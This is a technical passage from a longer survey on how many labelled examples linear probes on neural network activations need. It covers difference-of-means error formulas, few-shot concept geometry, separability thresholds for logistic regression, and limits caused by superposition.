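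Ndaoud also found that classifying a new example is about as hard when none of the n earlier examples has a label as when all of them do. A method can find the two clouds from unlabelled points, and it then needs only enough labels to tell which cloud is which. This result depends on only the concept splitting the activations into groups. In a real layer, a clustering method might well split the activations by the topic or language of the text instead, so the probe needs labels to find the right split.

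### When some directions vary more than others

To allow for unequal spread, let Σ be the covariance matrix within a class, the same for both classes. The average score is still about ‖μ‖², but both the noise in w and the noise in the new example now follow Σ, and the formula becomes

error rate ≈ Φ(−‖μ‖² / √(μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)/n)).

The term μᵀΣμ measures how much the activations vary along the concept's own direction, and no number of examples reduces it. The term tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions of the cloud. The variances are squared because each direction does damage twice: its variation makes the class averages noisy, and the new example then varies along that same direction. If every variance is 1, tr(Σ²) equals d and the first formula returns. The bend in the curve now comes at

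n = tr(Σ²) / μᵀΣμ.

The usual summary of how many directions a cloud really uses is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the principal directions, it is

D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that D equals d when the spread is the same in every direction and 1 when all the variation lies along a single line. D is usually much smaller than d. Across eight language models, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a D between about 3 and 7 for the part of the activations closest to the next-word prediction, and between 33 and 65 for the rest. D did not grow with the width of the model in either part. In the part closest to the prediction, it was about the same for a model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 numbers per layer as for one with 120 billion parameters and 2,880 numbers per layer. The inputs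 mattered more than the width, and a different set of prompts raised D in that part from about 4 to about 14.

The first formula sometimes works with D in place of d, and a few dozen examples can then be enough. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions, but the activations vary along only 64 of them, including the concept's own direction, with variance 1 in each. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and 100 examples, the error rate is 3.2%, compared with 27.5% if the activations had variance 1 in all 4,096 dimensions.

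A low participation ratio can also mean that a probe needs more examples. Suppose that all 4,096 directions have variance 1 except one, unrelated to the concept, which has variance 1,000. The participation ratio falls to 26, but tr(Σ²) rises from 4,096 to about a million, and the bend in the curve moves from 1,000 examples to 250,000. With 1,000 examples, the error rate is about 38% instead of 8%. The averages differ slightly by chance along the high-variance direction, and new examples vary so much along it that this difference outweighs the concept in the probe's output. Removing that direction from the activations brings the error rate back to 8%.

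The ratio tr(Σ²)/μᵀΣμ therefore determines n, and the participation ratio alone is not enough to calculate it. Published participation ratios also usually describe all the inputs together, while the formula needs the variation within a class. The trace tr(Σ²) is easy to estimate directly as the average squared dot product between two different activations from the same class, after subtracting the class average from each.

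Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, proved a closely related result for the maximum-margin classifier when d is far larger than n. Their upper bound on the error rate depends on the same quantities, ‖μ‖⁴ divided by μᵀΣμ + tr(Σ²)/n, plus a term for the largest single variance. The two methods have similar error bounds because independent examples are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so every example ends up about equally close to the dividing plane and gets about the same weight, as in an average.

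Cao and colleagues also worked out when the required ‖μ‖ depends on the dimension d. Suppose the k-th largest variance is k^(−α) and the number of examples is fixed. If α is below ½, the ‖μ‖ needed for a small error rate grows like d^(1/4 − α/2). If α is between ½ and 1, it does not depend on d, because the sum of the squared variances stays bounded as d grows. A layer can therefore get wider without a probe needing more examples, as long as the variances fall quickly enough.

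### A theory of learning from one to five examples

The best-tested version of this theory comes from neuroscience. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) wanted to explain how people learn a new kind of object from a few pictures. They approximated a new concept's cloud of activations by an ellipsoid with a centre and a radius along each principal direction. The learner averages the activations for m examples of object a, does the same for m examples of object b, and assigns a new image to the object with the nearer average. This is a difference-of-means probe with n = 2m examples and the threshold at the midpoint between the two averages.

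Their formula gives the error rate on images of object a as Φ(−SNR), where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ · [S + B/m] / √(1/(D m) + O_b/m + O_a).

| Quantity | Definition | Effect on errors for a |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, S | squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a² | more signal, fewer errors |
| Bias, B | R_b²/R_a² − 1 | more errors if a's cloud is the larger |
| Dimension, D | participation ratio of a's cloud | more dimensions, fewer errors |
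| Signal-noise overlap, O_a and O_b | variance of each cloud along the line between the centres, in the same units | more overlap, more errors |

Here R_a² is the variance of a's cloud, summed over all directions. The paper describes it as the average over directions, but the formula is consistent only with the sum.

The new term, the bias, arises because the average of a more widely scattered class is a noisier estimate, and noise moves the average further from new examples. The nearest-average rule therefore tends to assign examples to the less variable class. The effect can be severe when there are few examples. In one of Sorscher and colleagues' pairs of classes, the rule correctly classified 87% of the images of one flower, a prairie gentian, but only 44% of the images of the other, a plumbago.

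If the two clouds have the same covariance, the formula should reduce to the Gaussian one. The only substantial difference is that its tr(Σ²) term is half as large. Sorscher and colleagues kept only the terms that dominate when two objects vary in different ways. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) includes another term for the directions that both clouds share, which supplies the missing half. Any calculation for a typical probe should include this term, because true and false statements probably vary in much the same ways.

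### Why extra dimensions can hurt or help

Errors increase with d in the first formula but decrease with D in Sorscher and colleagues' formula. Both are right because they hold different quantities fixed.

The Gaussian formula fixes the variance in each direction. An additional direction brings additional noise, and the total variance grows. Sorscher and colleagues divide everything by the total variance, so an additional direction means that the same amount of variation spreads more thinly. If k directions share a total variance T equally, each has variance T/k, and tr(Σ²) is T²/k, which falls as k rises. The next table shows both cases for ‖μ‖ = 2 and only 10 examples, with μ along one of the varying directions:

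| Varying directions | Variance in each | Total variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 10.7% |
| 256 | 1 | 256 | 23.1% |
| 256 | ¼ | 64 | 0.7% |

The two conventions are easy to mix up. *When predict can also explain* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2024) uses the few-shot formula to study what happens when a model of brain activity contains M irrelevant noise directions, each with variance σ². It gives the signal-to-noise ratio for k examples per class as √(Mk)/σ², which would mean that adding irrelevant directions makes learning easier. Calculating the scores directly gives √(k/M)/σ², so irrelevant directions make learning harder because each one adds noise, as the paper's argument requires.

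We have to measure a real layer to know which convention applies to it. When St-Yves and colleagues compared regions of the human visual cortex and layers of image networks, they found that average signal tended to be lower where average dimension was higher, with a correlation of −0.86. Together, signal and dimension predicted 97% of the variation in overlap. A layer with more effective dimensions therefore usually has its concepts closer together relative to their spread, which partly or wholly cancels the benefit of the extra dimensions.

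### Tests on image networks and brains

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from the ImageNet collection. They chose 1,000 other kinds, such as coatis and numbats, from the larger ImageNet21k collection and recorded the 2,048 activations of the network's last hidden layer for 500 images of each. For every pair of new kinds, they trained and tested a probe to tell the two apart. The average accuracy was 92.0% with one training image of each kind and 98.6% with five. Probes on the raw pixels or on an untrained copy of the network were right only about 50–65% of the time.

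The formula predicted both the average error and which pairs of objects would be hard to tell apart. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) plots the formula's predictions against the measured errors for one, two and five examples of each object, and the points lie close to the predicted curve in all three cases.

Ten labelled images are enough in a layer of 2,048 numbers because the clouds are compact and far apart. The participation ratio within an object was about 35. Sorscher and colleagues also showed that if a probe reads only M of the layer's numbers, chosen at random, its signal-to-noise ratio is smaller by a factor of √(1 + D/M). With D = 35 and M = 200, that ratio falls by about 8%. A probe that reads about a tenth of the layer therefore does almost as well as one that reads all of it, so the layer's nominal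 width is a poor guide to how many examples the probe needs.

The theory also worked on recordings from the brains of macaques viewing 64 computer-generated objects in varying positions and against varying backgrounds. With five examples of each object, probes on 168 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, averaged 84% accuracy. Probes on the earlier area V4 reached 69%. On the same images, probes on ResNet50 reached 93% and probes on the older network AlexNet reached 80%. The participation ratio in the inferior temporal cortex was about 12.

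St-Yves and colleagues repeated the test on brain scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. The concepts were broad categories such as food, vehicles and sport, and the formula again very accurately predicted the error rate with five examples. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) extends this kind of theory to recent image models and to Qwen3, a family of language models, and reports that the theory also tracks the performance of ordinary linear classifiers.

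These results are strong evidence that the formula is right for the probes it describes, but they are a poor guide to the accuracy to expect on other concepts. Telling a gull from a pizza is easier than telling gulls from everything else, and ResNet50's training had already separated different kinds of object in its activations. A concept such as deception may have a much smaller signal, and the formula then predicts that five examples will achieve very little.

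A probe can be built without any examples. Sorscher and colleagues fitted a rotation that maps the word vectors of the 1,000 familiar objects onto the corresponding averages in the image network, then used it to predict the averages of new objects from their names. Probes built from these predictions reached 93.4% accuracy, slightly better than probes built from one real image of each object. The predicted averages were less accurate, but the line between them happened to lie away from the directions in which the clouds vary a lot.

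### The floor of an averaging probe

As m grows, every term in the few-shot formula shrinks except the signal and the overlap O_a. The error rate therefore approaches a floor, which can be much higher than the error rate of the best linear probe. For example, suppose only two directions matter, with μ = (2, 2) and variances of 1 and 16. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, and its error rate never falls below 17%. The best linear probe divides each coordinate's weight by its variance, so it relies mostly on the lower-variance coordinate and has an error rate of 2%.

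Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2024), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, found the same division for a probe that learns many different tasks from one set of activations. More examples remove the errors caused by low dimension and a weak overall signal, but not those caused by noise along the directions that carry the relevant information or by different pieces of information sharing a direction. Their formula also predicted error rates on activations from trained networks and on the macaque recordings.

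Learning the variances also takes examples, so averaging is hard to beat when labels are scarce. Sorscher and colleagues found that, on ResNet50, the maximum-margin classifier did about as well as averaging when there were roughly eight or fewer examples of each object, and better when there were more.

### Non-Gaussian classes, thresholds and correlated examples

The derivation assumes a Gaussian shape only in its last step, which converts the score's average and standard deviation into an error rate. A score is the sum of thousands of small contributions, so it is often close to Gaussian even when the individual numbers are not. This approximation fails when one non-Gaussian factor dominates. For example, if the variation along μ is always +1 or −1 and ‖μ‖ = 2, a probe with unlimited examples makes no mistakes, but the formula predicts a 2.3% error rate. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality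 in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) studies a family of data on which classifiers behave differently than they would on Gaussian clouds with the same averages and covariances.

A badly placed threshold can cause much larger errors than the shape of the clouds. Suppose the layer of 4,096 numbers has ‖μ‖ = 2 and 50 examples of each class, but the negative class has a variance of 2 in every direction instead of 1. The average of the negative examples is noisier, so the midpoint rule puts the threshold far too low. The probe recognises 99.9% of the positive examples but also calls about 93% of the negative ones positive. Its AUROC is still about 0.72, and a better threshold would make both error rates about 34%. *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data* (2010) recommends correcting the rule for the difference in scale between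 the classes. Choosing the threshold from the scores of labelled examples left out of the averages also works.

Finally, the formulas assume that the n examples are independent. Activations from the same prompt, or from prompts that follow the same template, resemble each other, so their noise does not average out as quickly. If the examples come in groups of k and the noise of any two in a group has correlation ρ, then n examples are worth only

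n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A researcher might label 1,000 tokens taken from 50 prompts, 20 from each. With a correlation of 0.5, these are worth about 95 independent examples, and in the layer of 4,096 numbers with ‖μ‖ = 2 the expected error rate is 28% instead of 8%.

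## Average-case theory: fitted probes with about as many examples as dimensions

Unlike a difference-of-means probe, logistic regression and maximum-margin classifiers adjust every weight to match the labels. This lets them correct for directions that vary a lot, but it also lets them fit labels unrelated to the activations. Which effect is larger depends mainly on n/d, the number of examples per dimension. For Gaussian data, statisticians can calculate a fitted probe's error rate exactly in the limit where n and d both grow while n/d stays fixed. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues found in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (2019) that the formulas match simulations once n and d reach a few hundred. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) reports that similar formulas also match learning curves on real data.

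### How many meaningless labels a probe can fit

Suppose a researcher labels n activations by tossing a fair coin for each. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a linear classifier can still get every label right. Let C(n, d) be the number of labelings of n points in d dimensions that a plane through the origin can produce. Now add one more point. Each of the C(n, d) labelings extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if a plane that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, because tilting that plane slightly gives the point either label. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so this happens for C(n, d − 1) labelings. Hence C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1), which leads to

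C(n, d) = 2 [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1) ].

A probe with a threshold behaves as if it had one more dimension. For four points in a plane, it can therefore produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the share of labelings that a probe with a threshold can fit, which equals the probability that n − 1 coin tosses give at most d heads. This share is exactly one half at n = 2(d + 1), or about two examples per dimension, and falls quickly around that point. By the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a probe on a layer of 4,096 numbers can fit about 98% of all labelings of 8,000 examples, half of those of 8,194 and about 1% of those of 8,400. Perfect training accuracy on 8,000 examples is therefore almost no evidence that the probe has learned anything, while on 12,000 it would be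 overwhelming evidence that the labels are related to the activations.

The theorem requires general position, which here means that no d + 1 points lie on one plane. Repeated activations break this condition, but a low participation ratio does not. The theorem counts every separating plane, including those that rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Unbalanced labels are easier to fit. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated that if 90% of random labels are the same, a plane can separate them as long as d/n is above 0.255. For d = 4,096, that allows up to about 16,000 examples. If only 1% of the labels are positive, their formula gives a limit of about 79,000.

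### When logistic regression has no finite solution

When a plane separates the training examples, the weights of an unpenalised logistic probe grow without limit, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist. Candès and Sur proved that, for Gaussian activations, such a plane almost certainly exists when d/n is above a sharp threshold and almost certainly does not when d/n is below it. The covariance of the activations makes no difference, as long as they vary in every direction.

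The threshold is ½ for balanced random labels, in agreement with Cover, and falls as the labels become easier to predict. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, derived it for the two round Gaussian clouds of the previous section, whose averages are μ and −μ:

threshold = the minimum over t of E[ min(H + t(G + ‖μ‖), 0)² ],

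where G and H are independent standard normal variables. G + ‖μ‖ is how far an example lies on its own side along the concept's direction, and H stands for what the other directions contribute. Setting t = 0 ignores the concept and gives ½. The table shows the largest training sets that a probe can typically fit perfectly when d = 4,096.

| Labels | Threshold for d/n | Examples n |
|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 0.50 | 8,200 |
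| Random, 10% positive | 0.255 | 16,000 |
| Two clouds, ‖μ‖ = 1 (lowest possible error 16%) | 0.27 | 15,000 |
| Two clouds, ‖μ‖ = 2 (lowest possible error 2.3%) | 0.048 | 85,000 |

When ‖μ‖ = 2, the classes overlap, so no probe can classify every new input correctly. A plane can still separate the training examples until there are about 21 per dimension, and most probing datasets have far fewer. On such a dataset, no set of weights minimises the loss of an unpenalised logistic probe, so the fitted weights depend on when the software stops.

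Candès and Sur checked the threshold with simulations of 4,000 examples. When 90% of the labels were the same, a finite solution existed in every run with d/n below 0.24 and in none with d/n above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other models of the labels and to elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian and some heavier-tailed ones.

### Inflated weights and extra variance

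Logistic regression can fit weights that are too large even with five or ten examples per weight, which researchers often treat as a safe number. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples in 800 dimensions, with labels drawn from a true logistic model whose probabilities mostly lay between 1% and 99%. The fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times their true values, and their standard deviation was 4.75 instead of the 2.66 given by the textbook formula. With ten examples per dimension, the weights were still 17% too large. The inflation was the same when each feature took only three values instead of following a Gaussian distribution.

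The inflation makes the probe's probabilities too extreme but doesn't change its direction. An input with a true probability of 90% typically gets 96%, which matters if a monitor raises an alarm at a fixed probability.

The extra variance does change the direction. From Sur and Candès's figures, we can calculate a cosine similarity of about 0.85 between the fitted and true directions. The probe misclassifies about 27% of new inputs, compared with 21% for the true weights. The variance also causes too many false positives in significance tests on single weights. The standard test at the 5% level flagged 10.8% of the features that had no effect, and at the 0.01% level it flagged nearly 14 times the expected number.

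Sur and Candès's theory can correct these errors because the errors depend only on d/n and the overall strength of the signal. Sur and Candès estimate that strength by taking smaller and smaller subsamples until a plane can separate the two classes, then reading the strength off the threshold curve. But *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) points out that the corrections do not apply to datasets that have no finite solution.

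### Why a perfect fit can still generalise

When many planes separate the training examples, most of them classify new examples poorly, but plain gradient descent approaches the plane with the widest margin. The widest margin comes from a direction in which all the examples help to separate the classes, and only the concept's own direction reliably has this property.

Deng and colleagues' formula gives the resulting error rate for two round clouds. For d = 4,096 and ‖μ‖ = 2, we can compare it with the difference-of-means formula:

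| Examples n | n/d | Difference of means | Maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 27.5% | 27.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 85,000 | 21 | 2.3% | 4.8% |

Both probes with 1,000 examples generalise well, although the maximum-margin probe could also have fitted random labels perfectly. The two methods perform almost equally well when examples are very scarce. With more examples, the maximum-margin probe does worse than the other because its plane depends on the examples nearest to it. When the clouds overlap, these include examples on the wrong side of the best boundary, and the probe has to change its direction to classify them correctly.

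A larger margin does not mean a lower test error in this setting. Montanari and colleagues studied activations from a single round Gaussian cloud with labels from a logistic model. As n grew, the maximum-margin probe's test error fell steadily, but its margin also shrank, because more examples leave less room for a separating plane. The classical margin bound they tested was above 100% throughout, so it guaranteed nothing, and it rose as the test error fell. The theorems on large margins still hold, but here the classes overlap, and the margin exists only because the dataset is small.

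### Peaks in the error, penalties and early stopping

More examples can make some fitted probes worse. The clearest case is least squares, which fits weights to score every positive example +1 and every negative one −1. With as many examples as weights, only one set of weights does this perfectly. It relies on directions in which the sample barely varies, so the weights are very large and mostly noise. With fewer examples there are many solutions, and the usual software returns the one with the smallest weights. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, found that the test error of unpenalised least squares peaks at 50% when n = d. Linear discriminant analysis, which corrects the difference of means for the full covariance matrix, gives the same direction as least squares, so it has the same problem.

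Logistic and maximum-margin probes need not have such a peak. Montanari and colleagues' curve, for example, falls steadily. Deng and colleagues did find a peak with logistic regression, but they held the number of examples fixed and increased the number of features the probe used. Each added feature supplied more of the signal, so their curve shows the effect of using more of a layer, not of collecting more labels.

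Penalising large weights removes the peak, because it prevents the very large weights that cause it. The best penalty strength depends on how the activations and labels are generated. For two balanced round clouds, *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) reports an earlier finding that an infinite penalty is best at every n/d, both for least squares and for the loss behind the maximum-margin classifier. An extremely heavy penalty turns a fitted probe into a difference-of-means probe, so this finding agrees with the table, where the difference-of-means probe never does worse. *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) proves that on such clouds a penalised probe can in some cases reach the lowest error that any method could achieve with the same examples.

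Aubin and colleagues reached a different answer because they assumed different data. Their activations form a single round cloud, and a plane through its center determines every label without noise. The error rate is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the probe's direction and the true one. Logistic regression with a well-chosen penalty came extremely close to the best possible error, and the maximum-margin probe came fairly close. Their errors eventually shrink in proportion to d/n, so ten times as many examples cut the error about tenfold. The error of a difference-of-means probe shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, from about 12% with ten examples per dimension to 4% with a hundred. It improves more slowly because averaging gives examples far from the boundary as much influence as those close to it, even though the close ones carry most of the information about where the boundary lies.

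Stopping the fitting early has much the same effect as a penalty. In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) trained logistic probes on 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions, with a tenth of the labels flipped and variances that fell quickly from one direction to the next. The test error first fell, then rose as the probes approached a perfect fit to the training labels.

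They also proved how much fitting the training labels perfectly can increase a probe's error. If the k-th largest variance falls like 1/k², a probe stopped at the right moment has an excess error of order n^(−2/3), and no method can guarantee a better rate. Halving the excess then takes about 2.8 times as many examples. If d grows like n log n, every probe that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/log n. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of examples, for example from a thousand to a million. The stopping point in the proof depends on the true weights, which a researcher does not know, so in practice they have to choose it using held-out examples.

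### Modelling the classes or fitting the boundary

A difference-of-means probe comes from a description of the two classes, while logistic regression goes straight for the boundary between them. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared the two approaches using naive Bayes, which describes each coordinate of the activation separately. With Gaussian coordinates whose variance σᵢ² is the same in both classes, naive Bayes is a linear probe with weights

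wᵢ = (μ̂ᵢ₊ − μ̂ᵢ₋) / σ̂ᵢ².

This is the difference of means with each coordinate divided by its variance. It ignores correlations between coordinates, so its error can level off above that of the best linear probe.

Ng and Jordan proved that logistic regression gets close to its limiting error with on the order of d examples, and that this error is no higher than the limiting error of naive Bayes. Their proof treats logistic regression as picking the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. With enough examples, that classifier is at least as good as any other linear classifier. If the true log-odds are not linear in the activation, real logistic regression may settle on a different classifier, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

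Naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with only order log d examples. The argument has two parts:

1. Each average is a separate, easy estimate. If the coordinates lie between 0 and 1, the chance that an average of m examples is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). A layer of 4,096 numbers has 8,192 class averages, and about 715 examples of each class make all of them accurate to within 0.1 with 99% probability. Doubling the width of the layer adds only 35 examples per class.
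2. Small errors in the weights must not change the classifications. The score adds up d terms, each slightly wrong, so the total error can grow in proportion to d. The score itself therefore has to be of order d for most inputs. Ng and Jordan show that this holds if a fixed share of the coordinates differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount, and the coordinates are roughly independent within each class.

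The second condition explains why n grows in proportion to d in the difference-of-means formula but only in proportion to log d in Ng and Jordan's result. The formula keeps ‖μ‖ fixed as the layer gets wider, whereas under Ng and Jordan's condition ‖μ‖² grows in proportion to d. For example, if the class averages differ by 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate, ‖μ‖ is 3.2 in a layer of 4,096 numbers and 6.4 in one of 16,384. If a wider layer does not separate the concept any better, the logarithmic result does not apply, and averaging also needs on the order of d examples.

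Ng and Jordan tested naive Bayes and logistic regression on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was usually better with few examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it with more, with exceptions mainly on small datasets. The comparison put logistic regression at a disadvantage because, when several planes separated the training examples, Ng and Jordan picked one at random, whereas a maximum-margin or penalised probe would have picked a better one. Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* and concluded that this two-regime pattern may not be so reliable.

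Averaging has no such advantage if the correlations must also be estimated. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse until n exceeds d. Ng and Jordan cite a 1975 result by Bradley Efron that logistic regression is only a third to a half less efficient than this version of averaging when the classes are Gaussian.

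### Which method to use at which n/d

*Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes logistic regression as the default classifier on the frozen activations of pre-trained networks. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, such as 200 examples for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the difference of means, or logistic regression with a very heavy penalty, is a better default. If a few coordinates vary much more than the rest, dividing each coordinate by its variance requires few extra examples. With so few examples, estimating the full covariance matrix is worthwhile only with strong shrinkage, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

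The choice of fitting method matters most when n is between roughly d/4 and the point where the training examples stop being separable, which may be 20d or more. Unpenalised least squares and linear discriminant analysis are unreliable near n = d, and running logistic regression until it fits every label can lose most of the benefit of extra examples. A penalty chosen on held-out examples protects against both problems. The penalties tried should include very heavy ones. If the heaviest works best, the activations probably resemble two round clouds, and averaging would work just as well.

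When n is far above d, fitted probes do better than averaging unless each class varies equally in all directions, because they can correct for unequal variances and correlations that averaging ignores. For a layer of 4,096 numbers, this means at least 40,000 labels, and more if the concept is well separated or rare. If an unpenalised probe still classifies every training example correctly, the dataset is not yet in this range, however large n/d is. Even in this range, the fitted weights may be inflated, so if a monitor uses the probe's probabilities, they should be recalibrated on held-out examples.

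## When many concepts share one space: limits that more examples cannot remove

The average-case formulas treat the spread within a class as random noise. In a real layer, much of that spread comes from other concepts. A sentence can be false, in French, about chemistry and in the past tense, and the layer has only d numbers to represent all of this. A probe for falsehood therefore also responds a little to French and to chemistry. Labelled examples help find the direction least affected by these other concepts, but more examples cannot remove the effect that remains.

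### Superposition and interference

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition. Only d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

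The standard model of superposition is a weighted sum. Each of the m stored concepts has a direction a_j and a strength z_j, which is zero unless the concept is active, and at most k concepts are active at once:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

When an image contains two concepts, an image network's activations are roughly the sum of its activations for each concept alone. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added a network's activations for a picture of an elephant to its activations for a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the activations for a picture that contained both.

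In this model, the score of a probe w for concept i has two parts:

w·x = z_i (w·a_i) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j (w·a_j)

The first part is the signal and the second is interference from the other active concepts. Suppose that w = a_i, that all directions have length 1, and that 99 other concepts are active with strength 1, each with an overlap of +0.01 or −0.01 with a_i. If the signs are random, the overlaps mostly cancel, leaving interference of typically about 0.1. If the signs are all the same, the interference has size 0.99, almost as large as the signal. The disagreement about how many concepts a layer can hold is mostly about which of these two cases a theorem has to cover.

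Some interference destroys information completely. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If all three are equally active, the directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when none is active, so no method can tell the two cases apart.

In other cases the activation still contains the information, but a linear function recovers it badly. Shi and colleagues also consider two independent concepts stored in a single number, x = z₁ − z₂, where each strength is 0 or 1. Replacing negative values of x with zero gives z₁ exactly, unless both concepts are present. The best linear estimate explains only half of the variance in z₁, however rare the concepts are. A yes-or-no probe does much better than this suggests, because the rule "x is above ½" also fails only when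 both concepts are present.

### Stored linearly, but not always readable linearly

Elhage and colleagues listed it as an advantage of linear representations that they make concepts "linearly accessible" to the next layer. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, showed that these are two different properties. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions. Linear accessibility means that every concept also has a linear probe whose score is within ε of the concept's strength, for every input with at most k active concepts. (Here ε is an error in the score, not an error rate.)

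If k of m concepts are active and the reading method can be nonlinear, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover their strengths. This is a 2006 result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering mostly-zero lists of numbers from few measurements. One method that achieves it is basis pursuit, which finds the list of strengths with the smallest total absolute value among those that would produce the observed activation. A way to remember the formula is that specifying which k concepts are active takes roughly k log₂(m/k) bits.

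Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes need far more room when many concepts are active. For a fixed ε, order k² log m dimensions are enough, and at least order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

are necessary. They also extended the lower bound to concepts that are simply present or absent, with a probe that only has to put its score on the right side of a threshold. Passing the score through an increasing function such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, doesn't help either.

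The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions:

1. Give each concept a direction whose d entries are +1/√d or −1/√d at random. The overlap between two directions is then the average of d coin tosses, and it exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2).
2. There are about m²/2 pairs of concepts, so with d of order (log m)/μ² all the overlaps are probably below μ.
3. Use each concept's own direction as its probe. At most k concepts interfere, so the total interference is below kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps it below ε and makes d of order k²(log m)/ε².

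The argument for the lower bound uses an m-by-m table in which entry (i, j) is the score of probe i when only concept j is active. The diagonal entries are close to 1, and the rank of the table (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most d.

1. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must therefore exceed ε/k.
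2. The same holds for the smaller table that belongs to any group of about m/(4k) concepts, so every such group contains a pair that interferes.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, says that if every group of a given size contains a linked pair, there must be many links in total. Some probe then responds noticeably to at least 2k other concepts.
4. At least k of these push the score in the same direction. An input with exactly those k concepts active moves the score by more than ε, although the probe's own concept is absent.

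A probe can read a concept perfectly without pointing along the concept's direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1) does the reverse, so both probes are perfect even though the stored directions are 45 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues constructed an extreme version in which each probe is nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores its concept. This requires long vectors, because if all the stored directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and ε is small, each probe must lie close to its concept's direction.

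### A million concepts with a hundred active

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once. With natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1, the formulas give these numbers of dimensions:

| Reading method, for every possible input | Order | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, sufficient | k log(m/k) | 920 |
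| Linear, necessary | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 20,000 |
| Linear, sufficient | k² log m | 138,000 |

A layer of 4,096 numbers is wide enough for nonlinear recovery but apparently far too narrow for linear probes. The constants matter a great deal, though. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery started to work at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which would be 1,840 here. The figure of 20,000 is only rough, because the theorem behind it requires ε above 2.2 for these values of m and k, and a probe with errors that large is useless.

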